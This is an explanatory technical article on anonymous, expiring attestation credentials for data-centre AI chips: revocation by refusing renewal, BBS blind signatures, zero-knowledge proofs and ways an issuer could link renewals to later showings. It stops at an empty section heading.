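# Expiring attestation credentials for AI chips: revoking a chip by refusing to renew it

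## What is an attestation credential, and why is an anonymous one hard to revoke?

An attestation credential is digital evidence that a computer chip uses to prove facts about itself, such as which company made it or what firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) it runs, to someone who cannot inspect it. The chips discussed here are the processors that train and run artificial intelligence systems in data centres, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). The United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones, especially to China, and its officials have few ways to tell where a chip has gone after it is sold.

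If a chip's credential expired after days or weeks, the chip would need a new one before then, and the issuer could cut the chip off by declining to renew the credential. The credential could also be anonymous, so that whoever checks it learns that the chip is genuine without learning which chip it is. Both ideas have a history in computer security, but no deployed system for AI chips combines them. Any account of the whole scheme therefore has to put together parts that engineers and researchers have published separately.

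### How a data-centre GPU attests today

An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its hardware, firmware or configuration, which a remote party can check. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, offers attestation mainly to support confidential computing, in which the hardware protects a customer's data even from the company that runs the server. For example, a hospital might use attestation to check that a rented GPU is genuine and its firmware unmodified before loading patient records onto it.

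Attestation credentials rely on digital signatures. A signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to confirm that a signature was made with the private key. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular party.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's confidential computing, describes how a GPU gets the keys it uses for attestation. At the factory, NVIDIA fuses a unique, permanent private key, called the device key, into each GPU and signs a certificate for the matching public key. To sign reports, the GPU derives a separate attestation key each time it starts, using a fused secret and measurements of its firmware (short digital fingerprints that change if the code changes). The device key then signs a certificate for the attestation key. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on a system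 for running AI on such hardware, likewise describes a key that is created at start-up and certified by the permanent one.

A party called the verifier checks all this. It starts by collecting five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver software. They form a chain from the attestation key through the device key to NVIDIA's root certificate. A tampered driver could supply a false root, so the verifier substitutes a copy it already holds. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

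The verifier then requests the report itself and supplies a random number that the GPU must include in it, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The GPU returns 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a piece of firmware or configuration, and signs the whole report with the attestation key. The verifier downloads the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the driver and firmware and compares the records with them. A single mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

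Whoever relies on the result, called the relying party, decides what happens after a pass or a fail. In a draft specification submitted to the IETF, which sets internet standards, the relying party checks the processor and GPU together before releasing secrets or cryptographic keys to them.

Anonymity breaks the check for revoked certificates. In the check described in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the verifier sends a query that identifies the certificate by its serial number, and the service returns a signed answer of good, revoked or unknown. The answer is valid only briefly, for one day in NVIDIA's sample. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the verifier's result also records the reason for a revocation and includes a warning if the certificate is on hold. If a certificate in the GPU's chain is revoked, verification fails, and NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that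 the user stop using the device or software and find a replacement. The guide describes nothing that disables the chip, so revocation has an effect only where someone requires a valid attestation.

Much depends on this lookup when a GPU's identity never expires by itself, as in a sample result from Intel (2026), whose attestation service forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA. The sample covers two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Each has a unique identifier and a status of "good", and the certificate chain behind each report expires on 31 December 9999, the conventional way to show that a certificate has no set end. (The certificates behind the reference values in the same sample expire in late 2027.) To withdraw a GPU's identity in that design, NVIDIA has to revoke it by name.

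### What identifiable reports give away

An owner may have nothing to hide in any single report but still object to a long series of them. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service is a cloud verifier that customers can use instead of their own. According to the privacy notice in the service's *Introduction*, NVIDIA collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity and certificates to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. It deletes the data when it no longer needs them for those purposes.

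The notice does not mention using the data to profile customers, but a log with those fields would allow it. The number of distinct identifiers gives the size of a fleet, or at least of the part that attests. IP addresses give a rough location. The times of the reports suggest when machines started up or moved between customers, which would allow a guess at how busy the fleet is. Cloud companies treat such figures as commercial secrets, and a foreign government might consider them even more sensitive. The risk extends beyond NVIDIA, because two unconnected verifiers can recognise the same GPU by its identifier if they compare records.

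Owners can reveal less to NVIDIA by running the verifier themselves. However, NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that a local verifier still calls the company's services for reference values and certificate status, and a status query contains the certificate's serial number. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an on-premises product for sites with strict data sovereignty rules or no outside connection. The product keeps copies of the reference and status data, so routine checks do not involve NVIDIA, but outside verifiers still receive a report tied to one identifiable chip.

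### Anonymous credentials and direct anonymous attestation

The crudest way to hide a chip's identity is to give thousands of chips the same key, so that a verifier cannot tell their signatures apart. But a thief who extracted the key from one chip could imitate any of them, and the manufacturer could not revoke the stolen key without revoking every honest chip that shared it.

Anonymous credentials, which the cryptographer David Chaum first proposed in the 1980s, avoid that trade-off. The holder of an anonymous credential can prove that it is valid without revealing the holder's identity. The scheme has three roles. The issuer, which for chips might be a manufacturer, an exporter or a regulator, grants the credential and usually knows the holder's identity when it does so. The holder, here the chip, keeps the credential and presents it when asked. The verifier sees a proof that the holder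 has a valid credential, along with any facts the holder discloses, such as the chip's model.

The verifier does not get a serial number, or anything else that stays the same from one presentation to the next. In a well-built scheme, it cannot identify the chip even if the issuer hands over all its records. The question of the issuer sharing records with the verifier hardly arises in NVIDIA's present system, because NVIDIA signs the certificates, answers the status queries and often does the verifying as well. A chip is anonymous only among the other holders of the same kind of credential, and no cryptography can remove that limit. If an issuer has issued that kind of credential to forty chips, the verifier knows that it is dealing with one of the forty.

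Direct anonymous attestation applies the idea to hardware. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, developed the protocol for the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in many computers. Manufacturers have since built the protocol into millions of chips, and Intel adopted a later variant, Enhanced Privacy ID, for its own processors (Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, *One TPM to Bind Them All*).

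The chip first creates a secret key that never leaves the chip. The issuer checks that the chip is genuine, which it can do using the chip's permanent key, and then grants a credential that covers the secret key. When the chip later signs a statement about its state, it attaches a proof that it knows a secret key covered by a valid credential. The proof reveals neither the key nor the credential, and the chip makes a new proof each time, so nothing visible links two signatures from the same chip.

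Some problems remained after deployment. Other researchers had already pointed out that the commands in the then-current version of the standard let the host computer extract more from the security chip than the designers intended. On one common type of elliptic curve, the flaw could cut the strength of the secret key from 128 bits to 85. An attacker who took over the computer could also identify which old signatures its chip had made, which defeats the purpose of anonymous attestation. The first proposed fixes either created new problems or were hard to build into the chip. Camenisch and colleagues then found fixes that needed only small changes to the commands, and the Trusted Computing Group adopted some of them. An attestation protocol for AI chips can likewise be sound on paper but lose its anonymity through the interface of the device that runs it. NVIDIA's documented GPU process uses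 identifiable certificates, so its engineers have not yet had to deal with this problem.

### Revoking a credential that has no visible name

NVIDIA's status service and a published list of revoked certificates are both forms of explicit revocation, in which the issuer announces that a particular credential is no longer valid and verifiers check for that announcement. Verifiers match the announcement to the credential by serial number. An anonymous credential hides its serial number, so the verifier has no number to look up.

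A verifier must not be able to tell whether an anonymous proof came from a particular chip just by knowing that chip's number. If it could run such a test for chip 4,017, which the issuer has revoked, it could run the same test for every other number in the catalogue, and no chip would be anonymous.

Cryptographers have three main answers:

- A revocation list with proofs holds traces of revoked chips, and each chip that signs must prove that none of the traces is its own.
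- An accumulator compresses the whole set of valid credentials into one short value, and the holder proves that its credential is in the set without showing which member it is.
- Expiry gives every credential a short life, and the issuer stops renewing the ones that it wants to end.

Enhanced Privacy ID uses the list with proofs. Every signature contains a random value and a tag that the chip computes from that value with its secret key. To revoke a chip, the issuer takes the value and tag from one of the chip's earlier signatures and adds them to the list. Every chip that signs afterwards has to prove, for each pair on the list, that its own key did not produce the tag, which a revoked chip cannot do. If the list has a thousand entries, an honest chip has to include a thousand proofs with each signature.

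Under revocation by expiry, the issuer, rather than the verifier, determines whether a chip has been revoked. The verifier checks only that the credential is valid and in date. The issuer keeps a private record of the chips it no longer wishes to serve. When a chip requests its next credential, it identifies itself with its device key, which lets the issuer, but no one else, see its serial number. The issuer then checks its record and either renews or refuses. The renewal protocols keep the new credential anonymous in use.

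The method has two drawbacks. First, a chip is anonymous when it presents a credential but not when it renews one, so the issuer learns something at each renewal. Second, a refusal takes effect late, because the chip can keep using its last credential until it expires. The time between the decision to revoke and the expiry date is called the exposure window. If credentials last a week, a chip that renewed an hour before the decision still has a valid credential for nearly a week.

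### Compromised keys and diverted chips

An issuer might want to revoke a chip for either of two reasons, and they have little in common technically.

One reason to revoke a credential is a compromised key. Somebody who extracts the private key from a chip can sign reports in its name on any machine, including one that is not an AI chip at all, and a verifier that accepts those reports is deceived about the hardware. NVIDIA does not promise that this cannot happen. Its white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists basic physical attacks, such as a device that listens in on the connection between GPU and processor, among the threats that confidential computing is meant to withstand, but places sophisticated physical attacks out of scope.

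The other reason is diversion, the movement of a chip to a user or place that its export terms forbid. A diverted chip can be a genuine GPU with a sound key, approved firmware and a true report. It then passes every test described above, because none of them checks who holds the chip or where it is.

Export controls more or less guarantee that such chips exist. An exporter checks the buyer against an official list of blacklisted organisations before the sale, and the control largely ends there. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, a smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators can need years to expose it and add it to the list. In one reported case, a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to order 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed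 them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. As of that paper, exporters and officials had no reliable way to know who held a chip once it had left the country. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise notes that the rules assume somebody can verify the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either. Evidence of diversion therefore tends to arrive when the chip is already abroad and working, with valid credentials.

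If a chip's secret key has leaked and the issuer obtains a copy, the issuer can publish it. Verifiers can then use the key to recompute the tags in that chip's signatures, and so recognise and reject them. This doesn't work for a smuggled chip whose secret has never left the silicon. Revoking a chip by listing its past signatures is also difficult, because someone must first establish which anonymous signatures came from it, and the scheme is designed to prevent that. The issuer could prepare for this by collecting a tagged signature from every chip at enrolment, while it still knows which chip produced it. But an investigator who traces a diverted shipment will most likely find serial numbers, on invoices, customs forms or the hardware itself. To refuse renewal, the issuer needs only those numbers and a record of which device key belongs to each.

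## How does refusing to renew revoke a chip?

The issuer revokes a chip by letting its credential expire and not issuing a new one when the chip next requests it. This works only if the chip cannot change the date on its old credential or present another chip's credential as its own. The cryptography that prevents both comes from research on digital identity cards and wallets. The steps below adapt that research to a GPU with a device key.

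### The protocol step by step

1. At enrolment, the chip creates a secret number, s, that never leaves the chip. It seals s in a commitment (a value that fixes the number without revealing it), signs the commitment with its device key and sends both to the issuer.
2. The issuer looks up the device key, adds an expiry value, e, and signs the pair (s, e) without seeing s. The signature is the credential.
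3. When a verifier asks, the chip proves that it holds a signature of this kind and that e has not passed. It shows neither s nor the signature.
4. Before e passes, the chip identifies itself to the issuer with its device key and asks for a signature on the same secret with a later expiry.
5. The issuer checks its record for that device key. If the record says to refuse, the issuer sends no signature, and the chip is left with a credential that is about to expire.

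Without the device key's signature on the commitment, the owner of one chip in good standing could ask for a credential that covers another chip's secret. *Solving Revocation with Efficient Update of Anonymous Credentials* (Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente, 2010) includes an equivalent step, in which the user proves that the commitment belongs with the public key by which the issuer knows them.

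### Signing a secret that the issuer cannot see

BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, suit this job well. One signature can cover several values, and the holder can disclose some of them and hide the rest. In the draft specification published through the IETF, the signature stays the same size however many values it covers. *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) extends the scheme to values that the signer never sees.

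The arithmetic uses points on an elliptic curve, which a computer can add together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the number from the result. Four fixed points, P, H₀, H₁ and H₂, are public. The issuer has a private key, x. The expiry e is a number, such as the week number.

The chip picks a random number b and computes the commitment:

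C = s·H₁ + b·H₀

The random part hides s completely, because for any other secret there is some b that would give the same C. The chip sends C along with a proof that it knows s and b. The issuer checks the proof, adds the expiry and signs:

B = P + C + e·H₂

A = B ÷ (x + r)

Here r is a number the issuer computes by hashing, and "dividing" means multiplying by the inverse of x + r in modular arithmetic. The signature is the pair (A, r). The draft adds a term for public information, such as the type of credential. To have a later date, a chip would need the A that matches a different B, and computing that A requires the private key x.

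Without the proof that accompanies C, a chip could choose its own expiry date. It could send C + 52·H₂ instead of C, and the issuer would add this week's number as usual and unknowingly sign a credential dated a year later. The proof prevents this by showing that C contains only multiples of H₁ and H₀. *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* (Orrù, 2024) also analyses a simpler version of BBS without this proof. That version guarantees only that a holder cannot end up with more credentials than the issuer signed. Revoking by date requires the stronger guarantee, which covers each credential's contents.

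So the issuer has to see the date but not the secret, an arrangement that Kalos and Bernstein call "partially blind". According to Green's *Anonymous credentials* (2026), Privacy Pass is the most widely deployed standard for anonymous credentials. However, a Privacy Pass user chooses the extra information in a token, and the issuer never sees it. A chip that could choose its expiry date this way could pick the year 9999 and never need renewal. Each Privacy Pass token also works only once, so a chip that attested a thousand times a week would need a thousand tokens, whereas it could reuse a single BBS credential any number of times.

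In blind issuance, the issuer still sees the signature it makes, and its records tie that signature to a device key. Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente explain that this does no harm because the holder never shows the signature to anyone, only a proof of knowing one. But the issuer must not have the chip's secret, s. If its database held every chip's secret and signature, a thief who copied it could make proofs in the name of any chip. Kalos and Bernstein give protection against such leaks as a reason to have the holder commit to a secret before issuance.

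### Showing the credential

At a showing, the chip proves this statement to the verifier:

*I hold the issuer's signature on (secret s, expiry e), and e is not earlier than now.*

It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and gives away nothing else. The building block is a type of proof called a sigma protocol, for which Orrù and Yun (2026), in *Interactive Sigma Proofs*, are drafting a specification. In the simplest case, a chip proves that it knows the number s behind a public point S = s·H:

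1. The chip picks a random number k and sends T = k·H.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge, c.
3. The chip sends z = k + c·s.
4. The verifier checks that z·H = T + c·S.

A chip that holds s always passes. Without s, a chip can prepare a correct answer for at most one value of c, because anyone with correct answers to two different challenges for the same T could calculate s from them. The exchange reveals nothing about s to the verifier, because the random k masks it.

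In practice the chip computes c itself, by hashing T together with a random number from the verifier. The chip then needs to send only one message, and nobody can reuse an old proof. *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs* (Bormann, 2026), a draft format for digital credentials, also includes the verifier's address in the hash, so that one verifier cannot pass a proof on to another. In direct anonymous attestation, the hash covers the statement the chip is signing. For an AI chip, that statement would be the firmware report, without the unique identifiers that accompany a GPU's evidence today.

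A proof about a BBS signature needs several equations of this kind. The chip cannot show A itself, since A would identify it as surely as a serial number. For each showing it therefore picks new random numbers, u and v, and sends three disguised points:

A′ = u·v·A

D = u·B

B′ = v·D − r·A′

If the signature is genuine, B′ equals x·A′. The verifier does not know x, but it can check this relation using the issuer's public key and a function called a pairing. The chip then uses a sigma protocol to prove that it knows the numbers connecting these points, and that D, with u divided out, equals P + s·H₁ + e·H₂ + b·H₀. This equation ties the proof to the secret and the date the issuer signed.

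Because u and v are new each time, an observer cannot link the points from one showing to those from the next. Orrù proves this for a closely related scheme, even against an observer with unlimited computing power. A large quantum computer could forge BBS credentials by computing x from the public key, but it could not use old recordings to find out which chip made which showing. Orrù's scheme avoids the need for a pairing by having the verifier hold the issuer's private key, which works when one company both issues and verifies credentials. If cloud customers or foreign data centres verified credentials this way, they could also issue them, so AI chips need the public-key version.

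A GPU could share this work with its server in the way Camenisch and colleagues describe for the Trusted Platform Module. There, the security chip keeps the secret and does only the calculations that need it, which correspond to T and z in the simple example. The host computer builds the rest of the proof. With a GPU, as with the module, the server still could not make a showing on its own.

A chip that can make only ordinary signatures might also take part. Bormann outlines an option in which the issuer signs the device's public key as a hidden value. At each showing, the holder proves that the device has just signed the verifier's request with the matching private key, without revealing which key it is. The draft does not yet specify a final method for that proof. If someone completes one, GPUs already in use could perhaps join without new circuitry, provided the proof supports their type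 of key.

### Proving that the credential is in date

The simplest solution is for every chip to have the same expiry. The issuer divides time into epochs, such as weeks, and signs the number of the epoch as e. At a showing the chip discloses e, and the verifier compares it with the current week. This adds nothing to the cost of the proof, which Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente present as a major advantage over revocation lists and accumulators. It also gives nothing away, as long as all the other chips disclose the same number. (An issuer could even leave out the number and switch to a new signing key every week, but then every verifier would need to get the new key in time.)

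An exact date reveals much more. If a credential expired at 14:32:07 on a given day, hardly any other chip would share that expiry, so two verifiers who saw it could conclude they had dealt with the same chip. Bormann therefore keeps dates out of the part of a credential that every verifier can read. Each date is instead a signed value that the holder can hide, using a range proof to show that it lies between two public limits.

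Suppose the issuer counts time in hours and a credential has 100 hours left. The chip sends a new commitment to the expiry time e and proves that it contains the same e as the signed credential. In binary, 100 is 1100100. The chip commits to each digit separately and proves that each is 0 or 1. The verifier subtracts the current time from the commitment to e without opening it, then checks that the committed digits, weighted 64, 32, 16 and so on, add up to the difference. If the credential had expired, the difference would be negative, and binary digits with these weights can't add up to a negative number.

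All chips must use the same number of digits, or the length of the proof would reveal something about the date. Nine digits would be enough if the issuer counted in hours and never issued a credential for more than three weeks.

In the draft's example, a credential expires on 6 August 2026 and its holder shows it on 28 May. The verifier learns the holder's family name, which the holder has chosen to disclose, and that the credential is still valid, but not that it has ten weeks left. The draft is a first version, and Bormann expects details of the range proof to change.

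Hiding expiry dates lets the issuer spread renewals across the week, or move a suspect chip to one-day credentials, without any verifier noticing. If chips disclosed their epochs, verifiers could spot a chip on its own schedule. Orrù likewise warns that dividing expiry into time frames, though simpler, can split the holders into smaller groups, weakening their anonymity.

Using a range proof makes the proof longer and gives a dishonest verifier a way to learn roughly when a credential expires. Both sides can see the "now" in the proof, so the verifier could supply a future time instead. If a chip can prove that its credential will be valid on Thursday but not on Friday, the verifier knows the expiry to within a day. The server should therefore refuse to help with a proof for a time that is obviously wrong. For a fleet that renews every week on one schedule, shared epochs are sufficient and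 simpler.

Neither method requires a trusted clock in the chip. The verifier compares the epoch number, or the "now" in the range proof, with its own clock and rejects anything out of date. An owner who winds back the chip's clock gets only a proof that the credential was valid at that earlier time. The scheme relies on the verifier's clock, and a verifier whose clock is a day behind will accept a revoked chip for a day too long.

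### Identified renewal and published updates

An identified renewal is much like the original issuance. The issuer sends a random number, and the chip uses its device key to sign that number and a new commitment to s. The issuer finds the device key in its records and decides whether to sign. Refusing one chip takes a single lookup. Since the chip has to make contact, the issuer can also require something before renewing, such as a recent firmware report. The issuer also learns that this particular chip is switched on and in use, which some owners will dislike.

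Camenisch, Kohlweiss and Soriente found a way to renew a credential without this exchange. They had large schemes such as national identity cards in mind, where obtaining a credential can involve a trip to the post office, and nobody would make that trip every week. The holder's contribution to issuance is the commitment, and the commitment does not depend on the date. So the issuer can keep C from enrolment and sign it again for each new epoch:

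B = P + C + b′·H₀ + e′·H₂

A = B ÷ (x + r′)

The new expiry is e′, and b′ and r′ are new random numbers. The issuer publishes A, b′ and r′ where anyone can download them. The chip adds b′ to its own b to get a working credential for the new epoch. Other people can read the update but cannot use it, because they do not know s or b.

To revoke a chip, the issuer marks its record and stops publishing updates for it. A chip stored in a warehouse for two months misses eight or nine weekly updates but needs only the latest one. The issuer must compute an update for every chip in good standing each epoch, so the method does not suit immediate revocation or epochs as short as an hour.

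An update can also change what a credential certifies. The same paper gives the example of a driving licence revoked for speeding, which could still prove its owner's age. An exporter could similarly downgrade a chip from "approved for large clusters" to "genuine hardware" instead of cutting it off entirely.

Their scheme uses a close relative of BBS, and the same calculation would work with the signatures described above, although Kalos and Bernstein do not cover updates. The calculation does not work with every anonymous credential. In Stefan Brands's system, the basis for Microsoft's U-Prove, the holder has to help make each signature. A chip could prepare a year's supply of half-finished signatures at enrolment for the issuer to complete one at a time, but the issuer could not change their contents later.

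Published updates have a drawback for export control because the chip no longer contacts the issuer. An exporter that wanted evidence before each renewal would have to collect it separately. Anyone watching the site could also see which entries had stopped receiving updates, so a refusal would no longer be private to the issuer and the owner.

### Why an anonymous request cannot exclude one chip

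Owners might prefer a chip to renew without identifying itself. It would present its current credential to the issuer, prove that the credential had not expired and request the next one. The issuer would see only what any verifier sees. The chip would also have to prove that the new commitment contained the same secret as the old credential. Otherwise, an unrevoked chip could collect credentials for a revoked one. Bormann includes a suitable proof of equality.

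However, the issuer could no longer refuse a particular chip. If its rule for answering these requests turned away chip 4,017 and served chip 4,018, anyone who applied the rule to a chip's proofs could tell the two apart, and neither would be anonymous. Orrù makes the general point that any two users with unexpired credentials are indistinguishable to the server. The issuer can therefore serve either every chip that has a valid credential or none of them. A chip that was enrolled honestly and smuggled abroad a month later could keep renewing indefinitely.

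The issuer might still recognise a request by its network address, but then the request would not be anonymous. A smuggler could also change the address.

To refuse selectively, the issuer would have to add a non-revocation check. At enrolment it could sign the chip's serial number as a third value alongside s and e, and the chip would keep that number hidden. At each renewal the chip would prove that its hidden number was not on a published list of revoked numbers. An accumulator or the tags used by Enhanced Privacy ID could also provide this check. Once the issuer revoked chip 4,017, that chip could no longer make the proof. This is consistent with the argument above, because the two chips now differ in what they can prove.

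Checking the revocation list at renewal would be less of a burden than checking it every time the chip shows its credential. The chip would prove to the issuer once a week that it is not on the list, and verifiers would never need the list. A verifier who sees a valid credential would know that the chip was not on the list when it last renewed.

With anonymous renewal, a chip that is switched off when its credential expires has no valid credential to present, so it has to enrol again with its device key. An identified chip can renew after any absence because its device key is permanent.

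A revocation list would be worth the trouble if owners refused to let the issuer see which chips were renewing. Renewal that identifies each chip is simpler for an exporter that wants to set conditions for individual chips.

### One chip over three weeks

Suppose an issuer uses identified renewal and weekly epochs that run Monday to Sunday, and chips can collect the next week's credential from Friday.

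Chip 4,017 enrols on the Monday of week 1. It creates s, signs the commitment to s with its device key and receives a signature on (s, 1). On Tuesday and Thursday it attests to two different cloud customers. If the customers compare the two proofs, they find that both are valid and share only the epoch number, which every other chip also discloses. On Friday the chip asks to renew. The issuer finds nothing against its device key and signs (s, 2).

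At noon on the Wednesday of week 2, an investigator sends the issuer a customs form showing that chip 4,017 went to a country its export terms forbid. The issuer marks the chip's record. The chip's current credential is still valid, and verifiers can't tell the chip from any other. On Friday the chip requests its week 3 credential. Its device key is genuine and its commitment is correct, but the issuer refuses because the record is marked.

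When week 3 begins, at midnight on Sunday, verifiers require a 3. If chip 4,017 discloses its 2, they reject the credential. If it discloses a 3 instead, the proof fails, because the issuer's signature covers a B that contains 2·H₂. Another chip's credential would not work either, because it covers a secret that chip 4,017 does not have.

The exposure window in this case was four and a half days, from noon on Wednesday to midnight on Sunday. If the customs form had arrived at noon on Saturday, the chip would already have collected its credential for week 3, and the window would have been eight and a half days. Early renewal protects honest owners if the issuer's service breaks down over a weekend, but it also lets a diverted chip collect its next credential before the evidence arrives.

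## What does the issuer learn each time a chip renews?

When a chip renews with its device key, the issuer learns which chip it is, the time of the request and the network address it came from. If the issuer requires a firmware report, it also learns what code the chip is running. Blind issuance hides none of this, because it protects privacy only when the credential is later shown.

An owner may object to the renewal records, or worry that someone will link them to the times the chip later presents its credential. Any renewal that identifies the chip creates a record, but linking that record to later presentations usually requires a careless design or a dishonest issuer. Most known remedies come from systems that issue anonymous tokens to web browsers and attestation keys to phones, and nobody has yet applied them to AI chips.

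### What a renewal record contains

The issuer uses the device key to find the chip's enrolment record, which may include its model, serial number and first buyer. The renewal request also shows that the chip was switched on and could reach the issuer, perhaps through a relay. It does not show that the chip was doing useful work, since an owner might power up an idle chip just to renew it.

The issuer can learn more by comparing the renewal records of different chips. A fleet of 10,000 chips that renews weekly produces 520,000 records a year. If 4,000 of those chips renew from one address within the same few minutes every Friday, they are probably in one data centre. If 500 of the 4,000 stop renewing, the owner has probably switched them off, sold them or moved them.

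The issuer also learns from firmware reports how quickly an owner installs security fixes and which chips still run a version with a known flaw. Owners might guard this information more closely than their fleet size, since anyone who stole the records would have a list of targets. Evidence of a chip's location, if an exporter demanded it, would be even more sensitive.

The issuer does not learn how often a chip attests, because the chip can show one BBS credential any number of times. With single-use tokens, the issuer would learn this from the number of tokens the chip requested.

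The effect of identified renewal on an owner's privacy depends on the owner's current setup. A customer who switched from NVIDIA's cloud verifier to weekly renewals and anonymous showings would reveal less than they do now, while one who already runs NVIDIA's on-premises product would reveal more.

### What the issuer can learn about later showings

An issuer that doesn't verify credentials never sees a chip show one. It can trace a showing only with a verifier's help or by being a verifier itself, as NVIDIA is today.

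The verifier knows when the proof arrived, from which address, what firmware the chip reported, and which epoch and issuer key the credential used. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) describes the same situation for web tokens and sets the goal that a website should be unable to match a token to the request that produced it, even with the issuer's help. The contents of a BBS proof meet that goal, but the issuer and the verifier both record times and addresses, which the proof does not hide.

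If a chip renews and attests from the same address, and only forty chips use that address, the issuer and verifier can together narrow an attestation to those forty. An unusual firmware version narrows it further. Davidson and colleagues suggest using an anonymising service such as Tor, which passes traffic through several relays to hide its origin. A data centre could get part of the benefit by sending all its chips' traffic through one gateway. Cloud customers generally know whose data centre they are renting from, so in that case a chip only needs to be indistinguishable from its owner's other chips.

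An issuer that worked with verifiers could also run a cruder test by withholding one chip's renewal and seeing which verifier stopped receiving valid proofs. Davidson and colleagues note that a website can learn something from a failed request, although it cannot always tell whether the request failed or the user ignored it. The chip's owner would notice the missing credential, so the issuer could not run the test often without drawing complaints. Cryptography cannot prevent this test, because the scheme is designed to let the issuer refuse a particular chip.

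### Matching a renewal to a showing by time

If a chip renews in response to a verifier's challenge, the verifier can help the issuer narrow down which chip it was. Suppose 100,000 chips renew evenly over a week, or about ten a minute. A verifier challenges a chip that has no valid credential, and the chip renews and sends its proof thirty seconds later. If the verifier tells the issuer when it sent the challenge and when it received the proof, the issuer will find only about five renewals between those times. Davidson and colleagues warn of the same problem when a browser requests a token in response to a website's challenge.

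The remedy is for chips to renew well before they need the credential. Weekly epochs provide this delay if chips collect the next week's credential from Friday onwards. Verifiers start accepting it on Monday, when the whole fleet switches over at once, so the time of its first use reveals little about when the chip collected it.

If a chip comes back from repair on a Wednesday and attests right away, the timing can reveal its return to the issuer. Waiting a random number of hours before attesting could obscure this, but few owners would want an expensive processor to sit idle for that reason.

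Another weakness of stored web tokens is that many users can collect them and pass them to one person to spend. Attestation credentials avoid this problem as long as each chip's secret stays inside the chip.

### Unusual expiry dates

A date can single out a chip even if nobody compares times. Suppose the same 100,000 chips renew evenly over a week, and each credential expires a fixed time after its renewal. The size of the group in which a chip can hide depends on how finely the issuer stamps the date:

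| Expiry stamped to the | Possible values in a week | Chips sharing each value |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 604,800 | Usually one |
| Hour | 168 | About 595 |
| Day | 7 | About 14,286 |
| Week | 1 | 100,000 |

If renewals were evenly spaced, one would occur every six seconds and no two chips would share an expiry time. If they occurred at random, about 85% of chips would still have a unique expiry time. Any verifier that saw that time could recognise the chip for the rest of the week, and the issuer could identify it from the renewal log.

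Groups of 14,286 shrink when a chip discloses anything else. If the fleet includes 700 chips of a rare model and each reveals its model, only about 100 of them share each day. Seeing several expiry dates from the same chip also narrows the group. Suppose credentials last two weeks, chips renew on a random day each week, and a customer rents one chip for several weeks. The customer sees a new expiry date each week and can compare the series with the issuer's log. Three dates would leave about 290 candidates, and six would leave about two. If all credentials issued in a week expired on the same date, every chip would have the same series.

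The Privacy Pass standard has no expiry date that the issuer can see, but a draft extension would add one. In *Privacy Pass Token Expiration Extension*, Hendrickson and Wood (2026) want all users to compute the date with the same rule, such as rounding the current time to the nearest hour, day or week. Google may already use something similar. In the IETF mailing-list thread *Whether to advance the Extensions and Public Metadata drafts* (2026), a Google engineer wrote that the company uses this work in production but did not name a particular extension.

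Hendrickson and Wood describe two ways rounding can fail. A device with a wrong clock may round to a different date from everyone else, and a correctly rounded date can be unique if only one device renews in that period. For AI chips the issuer sets the date, so errors in the chip's clock do not matter. However, an issuer could deliberately give one chip an unusual date. The server that hosts the chip should therefore compare the date on each new credential with the published date for that week and reject any credential whose date differs, unless the chip hides its date with a range proof.

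### A signing key for only a few chips

Each time a chip shows its credential, it reveals which public key the verifier needs to check the proof. An issuer that wanted to track one chip could sign that chip's credential with a unique key and ask cooperating verifiers to report any proof that passed under that key. The chip would then have no anonymity, even though the blind signing worked correctly.

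Any other visible field could serve the same purpose. Davidson and colleagues point out that an issuer can track one user with a single extra bit, by setting it to 1 for that user and 0 for everyone else. Each added bit doubles the number of groups, so seventeen bits could give each of 100,000 chips its own label. An issuer with no ill intent could still use many of those bits by including the chip's type, export class and region in the credential.

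The obvious defence is to publish one key for everybody and have each chip's server check new credentials against it. But the server needs to know that other owners see the same key. Davidson, Finkel and colleagues (2023), in *Key Consistency and Discovery*, compare several ways to find out:

- Clients can fetch the key from a shared cache, which works unless the cache is in league with the issuer. Using several independent caches makes that less likely.
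- A client can fetch the key from the issuer again through an anonymising proxy, so that the issuer does not know whom it is answering.
- The issuer can enter its keys in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. This only helps if somebody reads the log, and most software that relies on the similar logs for website certificates accepts a certificate without checking its log entry first.

An owner with thousands of chips could compare the keys those chips receive, which would expose a key meant for a single chip. To detect a key meant for one owner's whole fleet, owners would also have to compare keys with one another.

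The issuer must be able to replace its key in case somebody steals it, but each replacement is a chance to divide the chips into groups it can tell apart. Requiring each key to stay valid for a minimum period limits how often this can happen, but also delays routine replacement. The number of keys in force at once needs a limit too. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, checking a public directory is meaningless if it can hold any number of keys, since every client could have a different key from the same directory.

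No finished standard covers these checks. The draft by Davidson, Finkel and colleagues expired in January 2024, and a later proposal in the same IETF working group, *Checking Resource Consistency with HTTP Mirrors* (2024), expired that August. A scheme for AI chips would have to specify its own checks.

### Downloading updates without checking in

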